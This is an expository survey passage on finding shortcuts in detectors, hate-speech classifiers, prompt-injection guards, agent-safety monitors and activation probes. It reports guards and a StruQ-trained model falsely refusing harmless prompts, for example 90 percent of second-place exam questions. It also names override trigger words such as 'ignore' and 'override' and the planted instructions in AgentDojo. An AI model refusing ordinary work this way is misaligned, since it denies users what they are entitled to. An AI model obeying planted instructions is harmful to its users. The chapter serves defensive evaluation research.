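The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total strength of the features used, which favours using few of them. Suppose a layer has two values, x = (3, 4), and the SAE has learned three feature directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild x exactly from the first two features, with strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with strength 5. With λ = 0.1, the penalties are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours the third feature. SAEs usually have many more features than the layer has values, which allows each feature to be more specific. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features.

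The loss does not include the detector's score, so training rewards any feature that helps rebuild the layer's activity, even if nothing later in the network uses it. To test whether the detector uses feature j, a researcher can add a multiple of the feature's direction to x, run the rest of the network and compare the new score with the old one.

### SAE features in a face detector

*The Deepfake Detective* (Sahoo and Junkin, 2025) applied SAEs to a fake-face detector built on Qwen2-VL-2B, a two-billion-parameter model that processes images and text. The study examined five layers of the image encoder using 250 real and 250 fake faces. The detector had near-perfect accuracy on its training images, but the study did not focus on test accuracy.

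The paper's sparse autoencoder (SAE) had one eighth as many features as the layer had values, up to a limit of 16,384, so it compressed the layer's activity instead of spreading it over a larger set. At that limit, there are still about 33 features for every image in the study, and some may describe particular faces rather than anything general. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for sparsity. The main text reports that 5 to 15 percent of features are active on a typical image, while the appendix gives an average of 20.8 percent.

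To find out what the features responded to, the researchers took ten faces and added warped geometry, inconsistent lighting, blur at the edge of the face and mismatched colour, each at eight strengths. Most features barely responded, but a few hundred correlated above 0.5 with the strength of a defect. One feature in a middle layer was active mainly for strongly warped faces, and another in a later layer correlated with blur. Units in the network also began to respond to real faces once the researchers added the defects. This is good evidence that the network represents warping and blur, but it does not show that the original fake faces had these defects or that the detector relied on them.

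Sahoo and Junkin also pushed a selected set of features up or down and measured the detector's accuracy. Accuracy rose with a positive push, peaking at a strength of about 1.5, and fell with a negative one. The selected features can therefore affect the output, but the paper does not name them, so we cannot attribute the result to the warping or blur feature. Accuracy is also an ambiguous measure, because if the detector had been missing fakes, any push towards "fake" would have corrected some errors, whatever the features represented. It would be much more informative to measure how far each named feature shifts the detector's score, with random features as a control. Chandrasegaran and colleagues ran a control of that kind when they switched off CNNSpot's channels.

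### An AI judge looks for shortcuts in chest X-rays

In another experiment in their 2026 paper, Fel and colleagues audited a classifier trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. This time they also used SAE features to change the classifier's behaviour. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is visible in the X-ray, so a classifier can learn to recognise the treatment instead of the disease.

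The researchers built a training set in which a drain was a perfect shortcut for detecting a collapsed lung. Of the 1,152 X-rays, half showed both and half showed neither. They trained a linear classifier on the features of RAD-DINO, an encoder for medical images, and tested it on 100 patients, 25 for each combination of disease and drain. Accuracy on the worst combination was 33.3 percent, compared with 56.0 percent for the same classifier trained on balanced data.

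To look for the cause, they trained an SAE with 12,288 features on the encoder's output, keeping the 64 strongest at a time. They selected the 120 features that best separated the two classes and asked the language model Claude Opus 5.5 to describe what each one highlighted and score it from 0 to 10. In one prompt, they asked whether the feature marked a tube or similar device, and 24 features scored at least 8. In a more general prompt, they asked whether it marked a spurious cue rather than evidence of disease, and 38 features scored at least 8. These cues included drains, heart monitor leads, text printed on the X-ray and the edges of the image.

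The judge did not see any labels for drains. The researchers used the features it chose to sort a separate pool of 600 X-rays into two groups by whether they probably contained the spurious cues. They derived a small set of directions in the encoder's features from the differences between the groups, then retrained the classifier with a penalty for relying on those directions. Several versions matched or exceeded the 56.0 percent reached with balanced data.

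Discouraging the classifier from using these directions largely repaired its errors, which is much stronger evidence that it relied on them than a correlation between a feature and the score. However, this evidence applies only to the directions as a group. Removing the classifier's reliance on drains alone could explain the improvement, so the audit does not establish that the classifier had used heart-monitor leads or image edges.

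The search also relied on some prior knowledge of the shortcut. The general prompt mentioned medical equipment as an example of what to look for. The researchers had used drain labels to balance the pool of 600 X-rays, and they chose the training settings by accuracy on a validation set that also had such labels. An auditor looking for an unknown shortcut would have neither the hint nor the labels. A drain is also easy to recognise and name. If a feature responded to JPEG rounding or a decoder's marks, a language model that looked at the images activating it might describe only the skies and walls where the trace was strong.

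### Is the content of an image a shortcut?

Developers who study detectors' internal features disagree about whether detectors should use image content. Some treat content as a distraction from low-level traces. *NS-Net* (2025) reports that CLIP separates real from generated images well when their content differs but poorly when it is similar, and removes content information from CLIP's features. *LoRC* (2026) likewise warns that dominant content components can mask faint forensic signals. Others want to keep content information. *Orthogonal Subspace Decomposition for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* freezes the main components of a pre-trained network and trains only the rest, to keep the detector from overfitting to the fakes in its training data. Cheng and colleagues treat content, such as the number of fingers on a hand, as evidence to combine with pixel artifacts.

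Part of the disagreement comes from using the word "semantic" for very different properties. A person's identity is no evidence that a picture is generated, but a sixth finger usually is, because the generator put it there. A polished look is weaker evidence, since both generators and professional photographers tend to produce it. A method that removes all content discards the useful evidence along with the accidental correlations.

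Shuai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *When Detectors Forget Forensics*, make the most detailed case that detectors rely on image content. They propose that a detector built on CLIP falls back on properties such as identity when given an unfamiliar kind of fake, and call this semantic fallback. Their measurements address presence, correlation and use in turn.

To test whether the detector's features encoded identity, the researchers compared how similar the features were for faces of the same person and for faces of different people. Training CLIP to detect fakes reduced this gap only slightly on familiar data, from 0.333 to 0.317. On two unfamiliar face collections, the gap grew from 0.385 to 0.398 and from 0.392 to 0.413. The detector therefore still encoded identity.

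For correlation, they found the main directions in which frozen CLIP features differ between people. If the columns of U are those directions, the share of a feature vector f that lies along them is

r = |UUᵀf|² / |f|²

For example, if f = (3, 4) and identity varies only along the horizontal axis, r is 9/25, or 0.36. In all three collections, misclassified images had a higher average r than correctly classified ones. Identity may have interfered with detection, but it could also be that images with weak evidence of manipulation are both hard to classify and dominated by identity.

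To test whether detectors use identity information, Shuai and colleagues removed part of the identity component, replacing f with f − λUUᵀf, and trained a new linear classifier on the result. With the best λ for each collection, performance improved by 0.5 points on familiar data (from 84.8 to 85.3) and by 1.4 and 1.3 points on the two unfamiliar collections. The gains did not grow steadily with λ, and one value made performance on familiar data slightly worse. Shuai and colleagues interpret the gains as evidence that identity causes failures. But the new classifier used frozen CLIP features, not those of the detector whose errors they had studied. The experiment shows that a classifier can do slightly better with less identity information, but it does not show whether the original detector's scores depended on identity.

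Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Features*, disrupt content in the pixels instead. They replace each pixel value v, from 0 to 255, with

φ(v) = v − 256 · round(v/256, 2)

where the rounding is to two decimal places. The neighbouring values 100, 101, 102 and 103 become 0.16, 1.16, −0.40 and 0.60, so a smooth change in brightness becomes a jagged pattern. Values 64 levels apart, such as 36 and 100, usually become the same number, which removes much of the difference between light and dark areas. A second version replaces the formula with a new random table for every image and colour channel.

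The researchers trained a ResNet-50 detector on the Stable Diffusion 1.4 part of GenImage and tested it on all eight parts:

| Treatment of the images | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.0% |
| Low frequencies removed | 64.4% |
| Patches of 8 by 8 pixels shuffled | 70.7% |
| Patches of 2 by 2 pixels shuffled | 50.5% |
| Fixed pixel mapping | 98.4% |
| Random pixel mapping | 97.5% |

The photographs in GenImage are JPEGs and the generated images are not, so the mapping might have amplified compression marks. To check this, Zhou and colleagues trained a diffusion model on uncompressed photographs from RAISE, then trained the detector to separate the model's images from RAISE photographs. This detector still had a mean accuracy of 90.5 percent on GenImage with the fixed mapping. Neither class in its training data had been compressed, so it cannot have learned compression as a sign of a photograph,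 which is strong evidence that it learned something about generation. The result does not show that the detector would still work on compressed generated images, and it may well fail on them because the method depends on differences of a single brightness level.

The evidence that content was the original shortcut is much weaker. The mapping both disrupts content and amplifies faint pixel differences, and either could have improved accuracy. Shuffling tiny patches also disrupts content, but it reduced the detector to guessing. The researchers plausibly attribute this to the loss of useful patterns, but if so, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of content.

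These results are compatible with the regeneration experiments described earlier, in which a DINOv3 detector's score rose although the pictures kept their visible content. A detector can use both fine pixel differences and broader patterns, and different networks may rely more on one or the other. But the regeneration experiments contradict the assumption behind pixel mapping that low frequencies mainly carry content while generation traces lie in the high ones. Giving a generated copy the lowest frequencies of its matching photograph was enough to change the detector's verdict. The fixed mapping probably discards some of that low-frequency evidence along with the content.

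## Testing safety classifiers with word audits and paired edits

Text classifiers are easier to audit than image detectors in one respect, because an auditor can read the input and replace a single word. Hate-speech classifiers are the best-studied early case.

### Group names in hate-speech classifiers

Posts that attack a group usually name it. If most training posts that contain "Muslim" or "gay" are hateful, a classifier can do well by treating those words as signs of hate, but it will then flag ordinary sentences about those groups. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, cite a *New York Times* sentence about ethnic hatred among Africans. It contained the word "black", and their classifier labelled it hate speech.

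The researchers trained two classifiers on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. Annotators had labelled 2,027 of the posts hateful. One classifier was a logistic regression on word counts, and the researchers collected 25 group names from the words with the largest weights. The other was BERT, a pretrained language model that they trained further on the posts. BERT has no fixed weight for each word, because a word's effect depends on the words around it.

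To measure a word's influence on BERT, they used an algorithm called sampling and occlusion (SOC). The importance of a word or phrase p is

φ(p) = E[s(x) − s(x without p)]

Here s is BERT's raw score for "hate" minus its raw score for "not hate", and E is an average over many versions of the sentence. To measure the importance of "Muslim" in "My Muslim neighbour bakes bread", the algorithm uses a language model to replace the nearby words with other plausible ones, which gives several new sentences containing "Muslim". It scores each sentence, masks "Muslim", scores it again and subtracts. If three versions gave differences of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, the word's importance would be their average, 1.0. Plain occlusion masks the word only in the original sentence, so its result includes any joint effect of the word and its neighbours, such as an insult next to it.

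The 20 words with the highest average importance across the test posts included "muslim", "jews", "islam" and "homosexuality". They also included "nitrous" and "niro", which few auditors would have thought to test. These two may rank this high because BERT splits words into pieces and they resemble pieces of a slur.

A high importance score does not prove that BERT makes mistakes, since many hateful posts do depend on the group they name. Kennedy and colleagues therefore collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing the 25 group names in balanced numbers. They assumed that none contained hate speech outside quotations, so they counted any flag as a false positive. BERT flagged about 22 percent of the articles.

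### Penalising reliance on group names

The simplest repair is to delete the 25 names from all training and test texts. Kennedy and colleagues compared this with a training penalty:

L = L′ + α Σ φ(w)², summed over the group names w in the text

L′ is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and α sets the strength of the new term. Training now pushes the importance of each group name towards zero, but the classifier can still use the name in combination with other words.

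Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated most of the experiments. The table gives the share of news articles that each classifier labelled correctly and its F1 score on Gab posts. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall, and a perfect score is 100.

| Training method | News accuracy: original | News accuracy: 2021 rerun | Gab F1: original | Gab F1: 2021 rerun |
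|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 77.8% | 70.5% | 67.9 | 60.1 |
| Group names deleted | 89.8% | 84.4% | 63.4 | 57.8 |
| Plain occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 89.4% | 90.2% | 64.1 | 56.5 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 83.2% | 74.6% | 69.5 | 64.2 |
| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 90.1% | not reported | 66.7 | not reported |

In the original experiments, the stronger SOC penalty cut false positives on news articles from 22.2 to 9.9 percent and lowered F1 on Gab by about one point. Deleting the names cut false positives almost as much but lowered F1 by more than four points, mostly because the classifier missed more hateful posts.

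The rerun confirmed the bias, and its ordinary BERT flagged even more of the news articles. The rerun supported the SOC penalty less strongly. With α = 0.1, news accuracy rose by about four points, less than the standard deviation between training runs. On a second dataset, from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront, Kennedy and colleagues had found that the stronger penalty raised news accuracy from 92.3 to 95.4 percent, but in the rerun accuracy fell from 91.9 to 90.9 percent. In both sets of Gab experiments, the plain occlusion penalty greatly reduced false positives but also lowered F1.

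### Harmless prompts with suspicious words

Guards against prompt injection can make a similar mistake. In a prompt injection, someone puts instructions into text that a language model will read, such as a web page, to make the model act against its user's or developer's wishes. Many known attacks tell the model to ignore its instructions, so a guard trained on them may learn to flag the word "ignore" wherever it appears.

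Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test set called NotInject to measure this. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary prompts, then subtracted one rank from the other. A word that ranked 50th in attacks and 4,000th in ordinary prompts would have a difference of 3,950, making it a likely trigger. GPT-4o-mini removed irrelevant words, and three people with security expertise rated the rest.

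Li and Liu selected 113 trigger words from the remaining words. They had GPT-4o-mini write 339 harmless prompts, 113 each with one, two and three trigger words. They then had the model check the prompts for possible injections and reviewed them by hand. Four open-source injection guards each wrongly flagged more than 40 percent of the prompts.

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, September 2026) reports NotInject results for eight guards that look for harmful content in general. The team built one of them, LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the words of a text.

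| Guard | False positives: 1 trigger word | 2 trigger words | 3 trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.77% | 5.31% | 10.62% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% | 3.54% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.65% |
| WildGuard | 0.88% | 0.88% | 2.65% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.77% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.88% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These rates are far lower than those of the four injection guards in 2024, perhaps because general guards are not trained mainly on injection attacks. Granite Guardian's rates correspond to 2, 6 and 12 prompts out of 113, a fairly clear rise. No other guard flagged more than four prompts in any group, so most of the smaller increases could be due to chance. The three groups also contain different sentences, and a sentence written to include three suspicious words may be odd in other ways.

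A guard can avoid false positives by flagging very little. The three ShieldGemma models had average F1 scores between 35 and 75 on benchmarks that mix safe and unsafe text, compared with 85 for LLaDA-Guard. A good result on NotInject is also weak evidence of how a guard handles other words. WildGuard did well there but flagged 23 percent of the harmless prompts in PHTest, which includes questions such as how to kill a mosquito. Llama Guard 3 flagged about 5 percent.

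Li and Liu also searched for trigger words without a prepared list, by giving their own guard every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word cannot be an attack, so any entry that the guard flags reveals a bias. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless prompts containing the flagged entries and added them to the training data. The method is thorough and takes little compute, but it cannot find a cue that needs two words together or depends on the layout of a prompt.

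### Adding one word to a harmless prompt

NotInject does not include versions of its sentences without the trigger words, so it cannot show how those words change a guard's decisions. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a paired test with three versions of each harmless prompt: the original, one with a trigger word such as "sudo" or "override" added, and one with a neutral technical term of similar length and the same part of speech added. Any insertion can make a sentence longer or more awkward, but if only the trigger word raises refusals, those changes cannot be the reason.

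Li and colleagues report that a single trigger word increased false refusals by up to 50 percent, while the neutral words did not. Their comparison of different guards is less controlled because it compares the 113 NotInject prompts that contain three trigger words with ordinary harmless prompts from other collections, which differ in more than their trigger words.

They also tested whether position matters by putting two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. An ordinary Llama 3 model refused 0.5 percent of the questions in first place and 4 percent of those in second place. After training with StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, the model refused 6 percent of those in first place and 90 percent of those in second. The attacks in such training data often come late in the prompt, so the model had probably learned to treat the end of a prompt as suspicious. These refusals are clear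 errors, because moving an exam question to second place cannot make it harmful.

### A worked example with invented scores

The score shift, a classifier's score after an edit minus its score before, can also be used to test guards. The prompts and scores below are invented. The guard gives each prompt a score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). One edit adds the sentence "Ignore any typos." The control edit adds "Excuse any typos."

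| Invented prompt | True label | Original score | Shift with "Ignore" | Shift with "Excuse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a name for my cat. | Harmless | 0.02 | +0.40 | +0.01 |
| Translate this menu into French. | Harmless | 0.05 | +0.60 | +0.02 |
| Explain how tides work. | Harmless | 0.03 | +0.20 | 0.00 |
| Write a threat to send to my neighbour. | Harmful | 0.90 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Help me cheat a pensioner out of her savings. | Harmful | 0.80 | +0.12 | +0.02 |
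| Write a message to bully a classmate. | Harmful | 0.85 | +0.12 | +0.01 |

With "Ignore", the mean shift is +0.40 for harmless prompts and +0.10 for harmful ones. The sum, +0.50, is a strong bias towards "harmful" by the measure that Ricker and colleagues developed for image detectors. Both mean shifts in the control are +0.01, so adding a sentence explains almost none of the bias. If the classifier had only become less certain, the two mean shifts would have had opposite signs.

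At a threshold of 0.5, the verdict changes only for the menu prompt, so counting verdicts would miss the large score shifts in the other two harmless prompts. The harmful prompts are less informative because their scores had little room to rise.

### Three questions about guards for AI agents

Guards for AI agents judge actions such as sending an email or deleting a file. Their test data contain much besides the action itself, including tool names, tags and the history of the task, and any of these can become a cue. In October 2026, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, proposed an audit that asks three questions about a suspected cue:

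1. Does the cue predict the labels in the benchmark?
2. Do the guard's decisions correlate with the cue?
3. Does the guard's decision change when only the cue changes?

They answered the first question with deliberately crude rules. LinuxArena is a collection of agents' work on computer systems, including both honest work and attacks. Attacks had shorter commands, so the average length of an agent's commands separated the two with an AUC of 0.910. A monitor tested on LinuxArena does not necessarily rely on length, however. One monitor, built on Claude Opus 4.6, still separated attacks from honest work among runs with similar command lengths, with an average AUC of 0.896.

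Another crude rule labelled each step safe or unsafe according to how training steps with the same tool were usually labelled. The researchers tried it on 1,220 steps from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter planted instructions while doing tasks in areas such as banking. The rule had an F1 of 0.901 when the training and test steps came from the same areas, but 0.495 when the researchers held out one area for testing. Only 17 percent of steps used a tool that also appeared in another area, so the rule's high score came mostly from memorising the benchmark.

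For the second question, the researchers looked at a tag labelled "INFORMATION" that AgentDojo puts around planted instructions. All 352 unsafe steps had this tag in their history, but so did 321 of the 868 safe steps, in which the agent's current action was harmless. Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted to act as a guard, blocked 74.5 percent of the safe steps with the tag and 0.4 percent of those without it. For GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, the figures were 11.2 and 0.7 percent.

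A gap of 74 points does not prove that Haiku relied on the tag, because steps with the tag also have planted instructions in their history, which is a legitimate reason for caution, and they involve different requests and actions. Isolating the tag's effect requires changing only the tag and leaving the rest of the step the same.

### Repeated calls and a formatting placebo

For the third question, Demirkiran and Ernstberger chose 64 tagged steps, eight safe and eight unsafe from each of four areas of work. They made these versions of each step:

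- the original
- one in which the tag read "UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL_CONTENT" instead of "INFORMATION"
- one in which a meaningless code replaced the tool's name, while its description stayed the same
- one with both changes
- a placebo that altered only the spacing of the data format

A language model can give different answers to the same input, so the researchers sent each version to each guard three times, in mixed order. That made 960 calls per guard. They then calculated the average change in the probability of blocking:

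Δ = (1/n) Σ [P(block | edited step) − P(block | original step)], summed over the n steps

This is a mean score shift with the probability of blocking in place of the score. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Edit | Haiku 4.5, all steps | Haiku 4.5, safe steps only | GPT-5.6 Luna, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag reworded | −8.33 | −16.67 | 0.00 |
| Tool name replaced with a code | +11.46 | +22.92 | +1.04 |
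| Placebo | −1.56 | −3.13 | +1.04 |

Both guards blocked every unsafe step in every call, so the edits changed only the number of false positives. Haiku blocked 51 of the 96 calls on the original safe steps, 35 after the tag changed and 73 after the tool names changed. After subtracting the placebo's effect, the tag edit lowered Haiku's blocking by 6.77 points and the tool-name edit raised it by 13.02, and both 95 percent ranges exclude zero. With both edits together, the effects partly cancelled and blocking fell by 2.60 points.

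Haiku's measured accuracy therefore depended heavily on the benchmark's wording. It was 73.4 percent on the original steps, 81.8 percent with the new tag and 62.0 percent with the coded tool names. Two teams that formatted the same steps differently could have reported accuracies almost 20 points apart for the same guard.

The repeated calls mattered most for Luna, whose decisions differed about 7 percent of the time between calls on identical inputs. Comparing one original call with one edited call would have shown about the same rate of change, which the researchers might have mistaken for sensitivity to the edit. A third guard, a version of the specialised TS-Guard model that always gives the same answer to the same input, changed its decision on 3 of the 64 steps when the tag changed.

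These results show that Haiku was sensitive to the edits, but not that its reaction was wrong. The new tag marks the text more clearly as coming from an untrusted source, which may have helped Haiku separate the planted instructions from the agent's harmless action. A tool with a meaningless name may also deserve more suspicion, even if its description is intact. Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge both problems. They also chose Haiku because it had the largest gap in the second test, so its results are not typical of guards.

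### Searching for shortcuts that nobody has listed

All of these audits except the vocabulary search start with a cue that someone suspects. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search for cues as well as the test. Their method, published in August 2026, has four main steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads batches of training texts without their labels and suggests superficial patterns. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false, for example by checking whether a text contains any word from a list.
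2. The programs run on 5,000 training texts. The method keeps patterns that are clearly associated with a label, provided that the association also appears in a part of the data set aside for checking.
3. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. The program confirms that the pattern has gone, and a different language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label.
4. The classifier scores both versions. The method counts a pattern as a shortcut if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

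Ravuru and Srivastava applied this to CivilComments, a large set of online comments labelled for toxicity. GPT-4o generated 1,695 candidate patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty programs left 223, and the statistical step selected ten. Classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa, two models of similar design, relied on all ten. The table shows six of them.

| Pattern removed | Average change in BERT's probability of "toxic" |
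|---|---|
| Derogatory terms such as "idiot" | −66.8 points |
| Names of ethnic, racial or religious groups | −52.1 points |
| Terms for sexual orientation | −49.4 points |
| Religious keywords | −43.0 points |
| Frequent use of "you" | −39.7 points |
| Interjections | −24.3 points |

The search found the group-name bias again without being given a list of names. A simpler search for single words associated with toxicity produced only insults in its top ten. The figures for individual patterns are probably too high, because the rewrites often removed several patterns at once. When the researchers removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten, all except interjections, still passed the test on BERT.

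They also tested classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns found, and RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa's scores barely changed on the same rewritten texts for the other three patterns BERT used. This is good evidence that two models trained on the same data can learn different shortcuts.

The result for the tenth pattern is less convincing. This pattern is a word such as "always" in one sentence and a word such as "never" in the other, and of all ten it had the strongest association with a label. Ravuru and Srivastava cite its failure in step 4 as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a pattern that is strongly associated with a label. But they had only 27 usable pairs for it. The average fall on BERT was 7.4 points, close to the 7.9 points for negation words, which passed with 421 pairs. BERT may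 well use the pattern, but the test was too small to show it.

A third experiment served as a partial control. In film reviews, words such as "terrible" and "excellent" strongly predict the label, but they are legitimate evidence of the reviewer's opinion. When GPT-4o removed these words and kept the opinion, BERT's scores changed by less than one point on average, and none of the 13 patterns tested counted as a shortcut. BERT could evidently recognise the opinion from the rest of the review. The result also suggests that GPT-4o's rewriting does not shift scores much by itself, at least in reviews.

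Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns to repair a BERT classifier by assembling balanced groups of comments and retraining its last layer on them. They measured accuracy separately for toxic and non-toxic comments about each of eight identities. The lowest of these 16 accuracies rose from 59.0 to 71.8 percent, slightly above the 70.1 percent that earlier researchers had reached with hand-labelled identities. In another retraining method, replacing simpler word lists with the patterns reduced errors on non-toxic comments about every identity but caused the classifier to miss more toxic ones. Kennedy and colleagues found a similar drawback to deleting group names.

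The first two steps also work on the comparison data used to evaluate reward models. In one part of the benchmark RewardBench 2, responses of more than 300 words were much more likely to be rejected. The researchers had no reward model to test there, so they could answer only the first of Demirkiran and Ernstberger's three questions. In every setting, the search finds only patterns that a short program can check, and it misses shortcuts based on topic or style.

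### Edits that change the right answer

Rewording a text can change whether it is harmful, whereas JPEG compression never changes whether an image was generated. "Muslims should not be allowed to vote" is hateful, while "Children should not be allowed to vote" describes the law in most countries. A good hate-speech classifier should give the second sentence a much lower score, so an auditor would be wrong to count that drop as group-name bias.

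The problem is worst when the suspected cue is also part of what makes a text harmful. Derogatory terms had the largest effect in the CivilComments test, but an insult is often what makes a comment toxic. Removing "idiot" shows a shortcut only if the rewritten comment is still toxic for another reason. Otherwise the classifier has responded correctly to a milder comment.

Ravuru and Srivastava checked more carefully than most that their rewrites preserved the label. They had Qwen3-32B label each rewritten sentence pair without telling it the label they expected. On a set of deliberately ambiguous sentence pairs, its answers agreed with the majority of human annotators 80.3 percent of the time. A human reviewer also read 100 of the accepted rewrites and found that the label had survived in 49 of 50 comments and 45 of 50 sentence pairs. The five failures among the sentence pairs were borderline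 cases in which the rewrite had softened the meaning, for instance by changing "never" to "rarely". This review is reassuring overall, but it relied on one person and covered only five rewrites per pattern, too few to settle the question about derogatory terms. Demirkiran and Ernstberger did not have their edits checked by anyone who was unaware of which version was which.

Some edits avoid most of the difficulty because they don't change the words, such as changing the spacing of a data format or swapping the order of two exam questions. Lek and colleagues also kept the text under judgment the same and changed only its context. They paired each of 250 safe responses once with a safe prompt and once with an unsafe prompt, then had guard models classify the response. Qwen3Guard flagged the responses 42.4 percentage points more often after unsafe prompts, WildGuard 30.8 points and LLaDA-Guard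 6.0 points. ShieldGemma, which has separate instructions for judging prompts and responses, showed no difference.

However, editing the prompt can change what an unchanged response means. "Yes, that amount is enough" is harmless after a question about salt in a soup but not after one about poison. Someone has to read the response with both prompts before counting a changed verdict as an error.

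## Looking inside probes, guard models and reward models

Editing a prompt shows how its wording affects a guard's verdict. Activation probes can learn shortcuts too, even though they use the internal activity of the model that processes the prompt, which should reflect what the prompt means. A probe is trained on labelled examples like any other classifier, and it can rely on whatever internal pattern separates them.

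### How a probe can learn the wrong direction

As a formula, the score that a linear probe gives to a prompt of n tokens is

s = (1/n) Σ w · x_j + b, summed over the tokens j

Here x_j is the list of values that the main model computes for token j at one layer, w holds the weights and b is a constant. Some probes skip the average and use only the last token's values. In both versions, training sets w and b so that harmful prompts score above zero and harmless ones below. The weights w define a direction in the space of these values, and the score measures how far the prompt's values extend along it.

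Many directions can separate the same examples. Suppose a layer has two values. The first is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, and the second is 3 for questions and 0 for instructions. If every harmful training prompt is a question and every harmless one is an instruction, all the training data sit at two points, (1, 3) and (0, 0). A support vector machine, a standard classifier that finds the boundary with the widest margin, will have w = (0.2, 0.6) and b = −1, which separates the two groups perfectly with scores of +1 and −1. But a harmful instruction, at (1, 0), scores −0.8, and a harmless question, at (0, 3), scores +0.8. Both are misclassified, although the first value alone identifies harm exactly. The classifier gives more weight to the second value because it differs more between the two training groups.

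### Near-perfect probes that missed new harmful prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained support vector machines on the last token's values in seven open models. Their harmless examples came from Alpaca, a collection of instructions, and their harmful examples from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On held-out prompts from the same collections, every probe was at least 98 percent accurate. The table gives the accuracy of five of the 14 probes, including on three collections not used in training.

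| Model | Harmful training prompts | Familiar data | Dolly (all harmless) | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.6% | 29.5% | 34.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 79.2% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
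| Qwen2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |

None of the 14 probes caught more than 30.5 percent of HarmBench's harmful prompts. A badly placed threshold could produce such low figures even if a probe ranked most prompts correctly, as happens with some image detectors. The results on Dolly count against this explanation for at least one probe, the larger Gemma model's probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions. It flagged about 10 percent of Dolly's harmless prompts and nothing from HarmBench, so it ranked those harmless prompts above every HarmBench prompt.

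Sentence form may explain this. Alpaca consists mostly of instructions, and the two harmful training collections mostly of questions. HarmBench and AdvBench, like Alpaca, contain mostly instructions, while Dolly has many questions. A probe that learned to recognise questions would do very well on familiar data, miss most of HarmBench and wrongly flag part of Dolly. If so, the collections created a shortcut in the same way as the mismatched file formats in GenImage. Wang and colleagues tested the influence of phrasing more generally but did not isolate questions as a cue.

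### Harmless content in a harmful prompt's phrasing

They first compared the probes with naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short word sequences. The naive Bayes classifiers were 84 to 100 percent accurate on familiar data, mostly above 95. The collections evidently differ so much in vocabulary that a classifier can be highly accurate on them without understanding harm. However, the comparison covered only familiar data, and two classifiers can reach similar accuracy using different features.

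A more direct test used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt with harmless content while keeping its grammar and length, so that a request to make a bomb became one to make bread. The probes still flagged 63 to 92 percent of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o then rephrased some of them, the probes correctly labelled 83 to 100 percent of the rephrased prompts as harmless. Changing only the phrasing therefore changed most of the verdicts.

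Two details make the first of these results look somewhat worse than it should. GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacement words that sounded like the originals, which can produce odd sentences. The test also seems to have included rewrites of prompts from the probes' training data. MaliciousInstruct has 100 prompts, so testing on a held-out fifth would give results in steps of 5 percent, but the reported figures include 11 and 17 percent. A near-copy of a harmful training prompt will produce similar internal activity. The test also lacks a fourth combination, harmful content in new phrasing, although the failures on HarmBench and AdvBench partly cover it.

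The probes also reacted to individual words, wrongly flagging 40 to 80 percent of harmless prompts that contained trigger words. Reading a different layer did not solve the problem. In three models, probes on the first layer, where little processing has happened, were already 94 to 98 percent accurate on data like their training data. They caught 23 to 33 percent of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, compared with 32 to 46 percent for probes on the middle layer.

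When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were safe, the models classified at least 96.5 percent of HarmBench correctly, so they could recognise the harm that the probes missed. Asking may have helped, because the question specifies what to look for, and the activity of the last token may represent harm more clearly after such a question than without one.

### Probes for Gemini

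The probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini had much broader training data, including harmless requests that closely resemble cyberattacks. The researchers also had to solve a problem with averaging token scores over long prompts. Suppose 20 tokens in a document of 10,000 score +5 and the rest score −0.1. The average is (100 − 998)/10,000, or about −0.09, so the probe does not flag the document.

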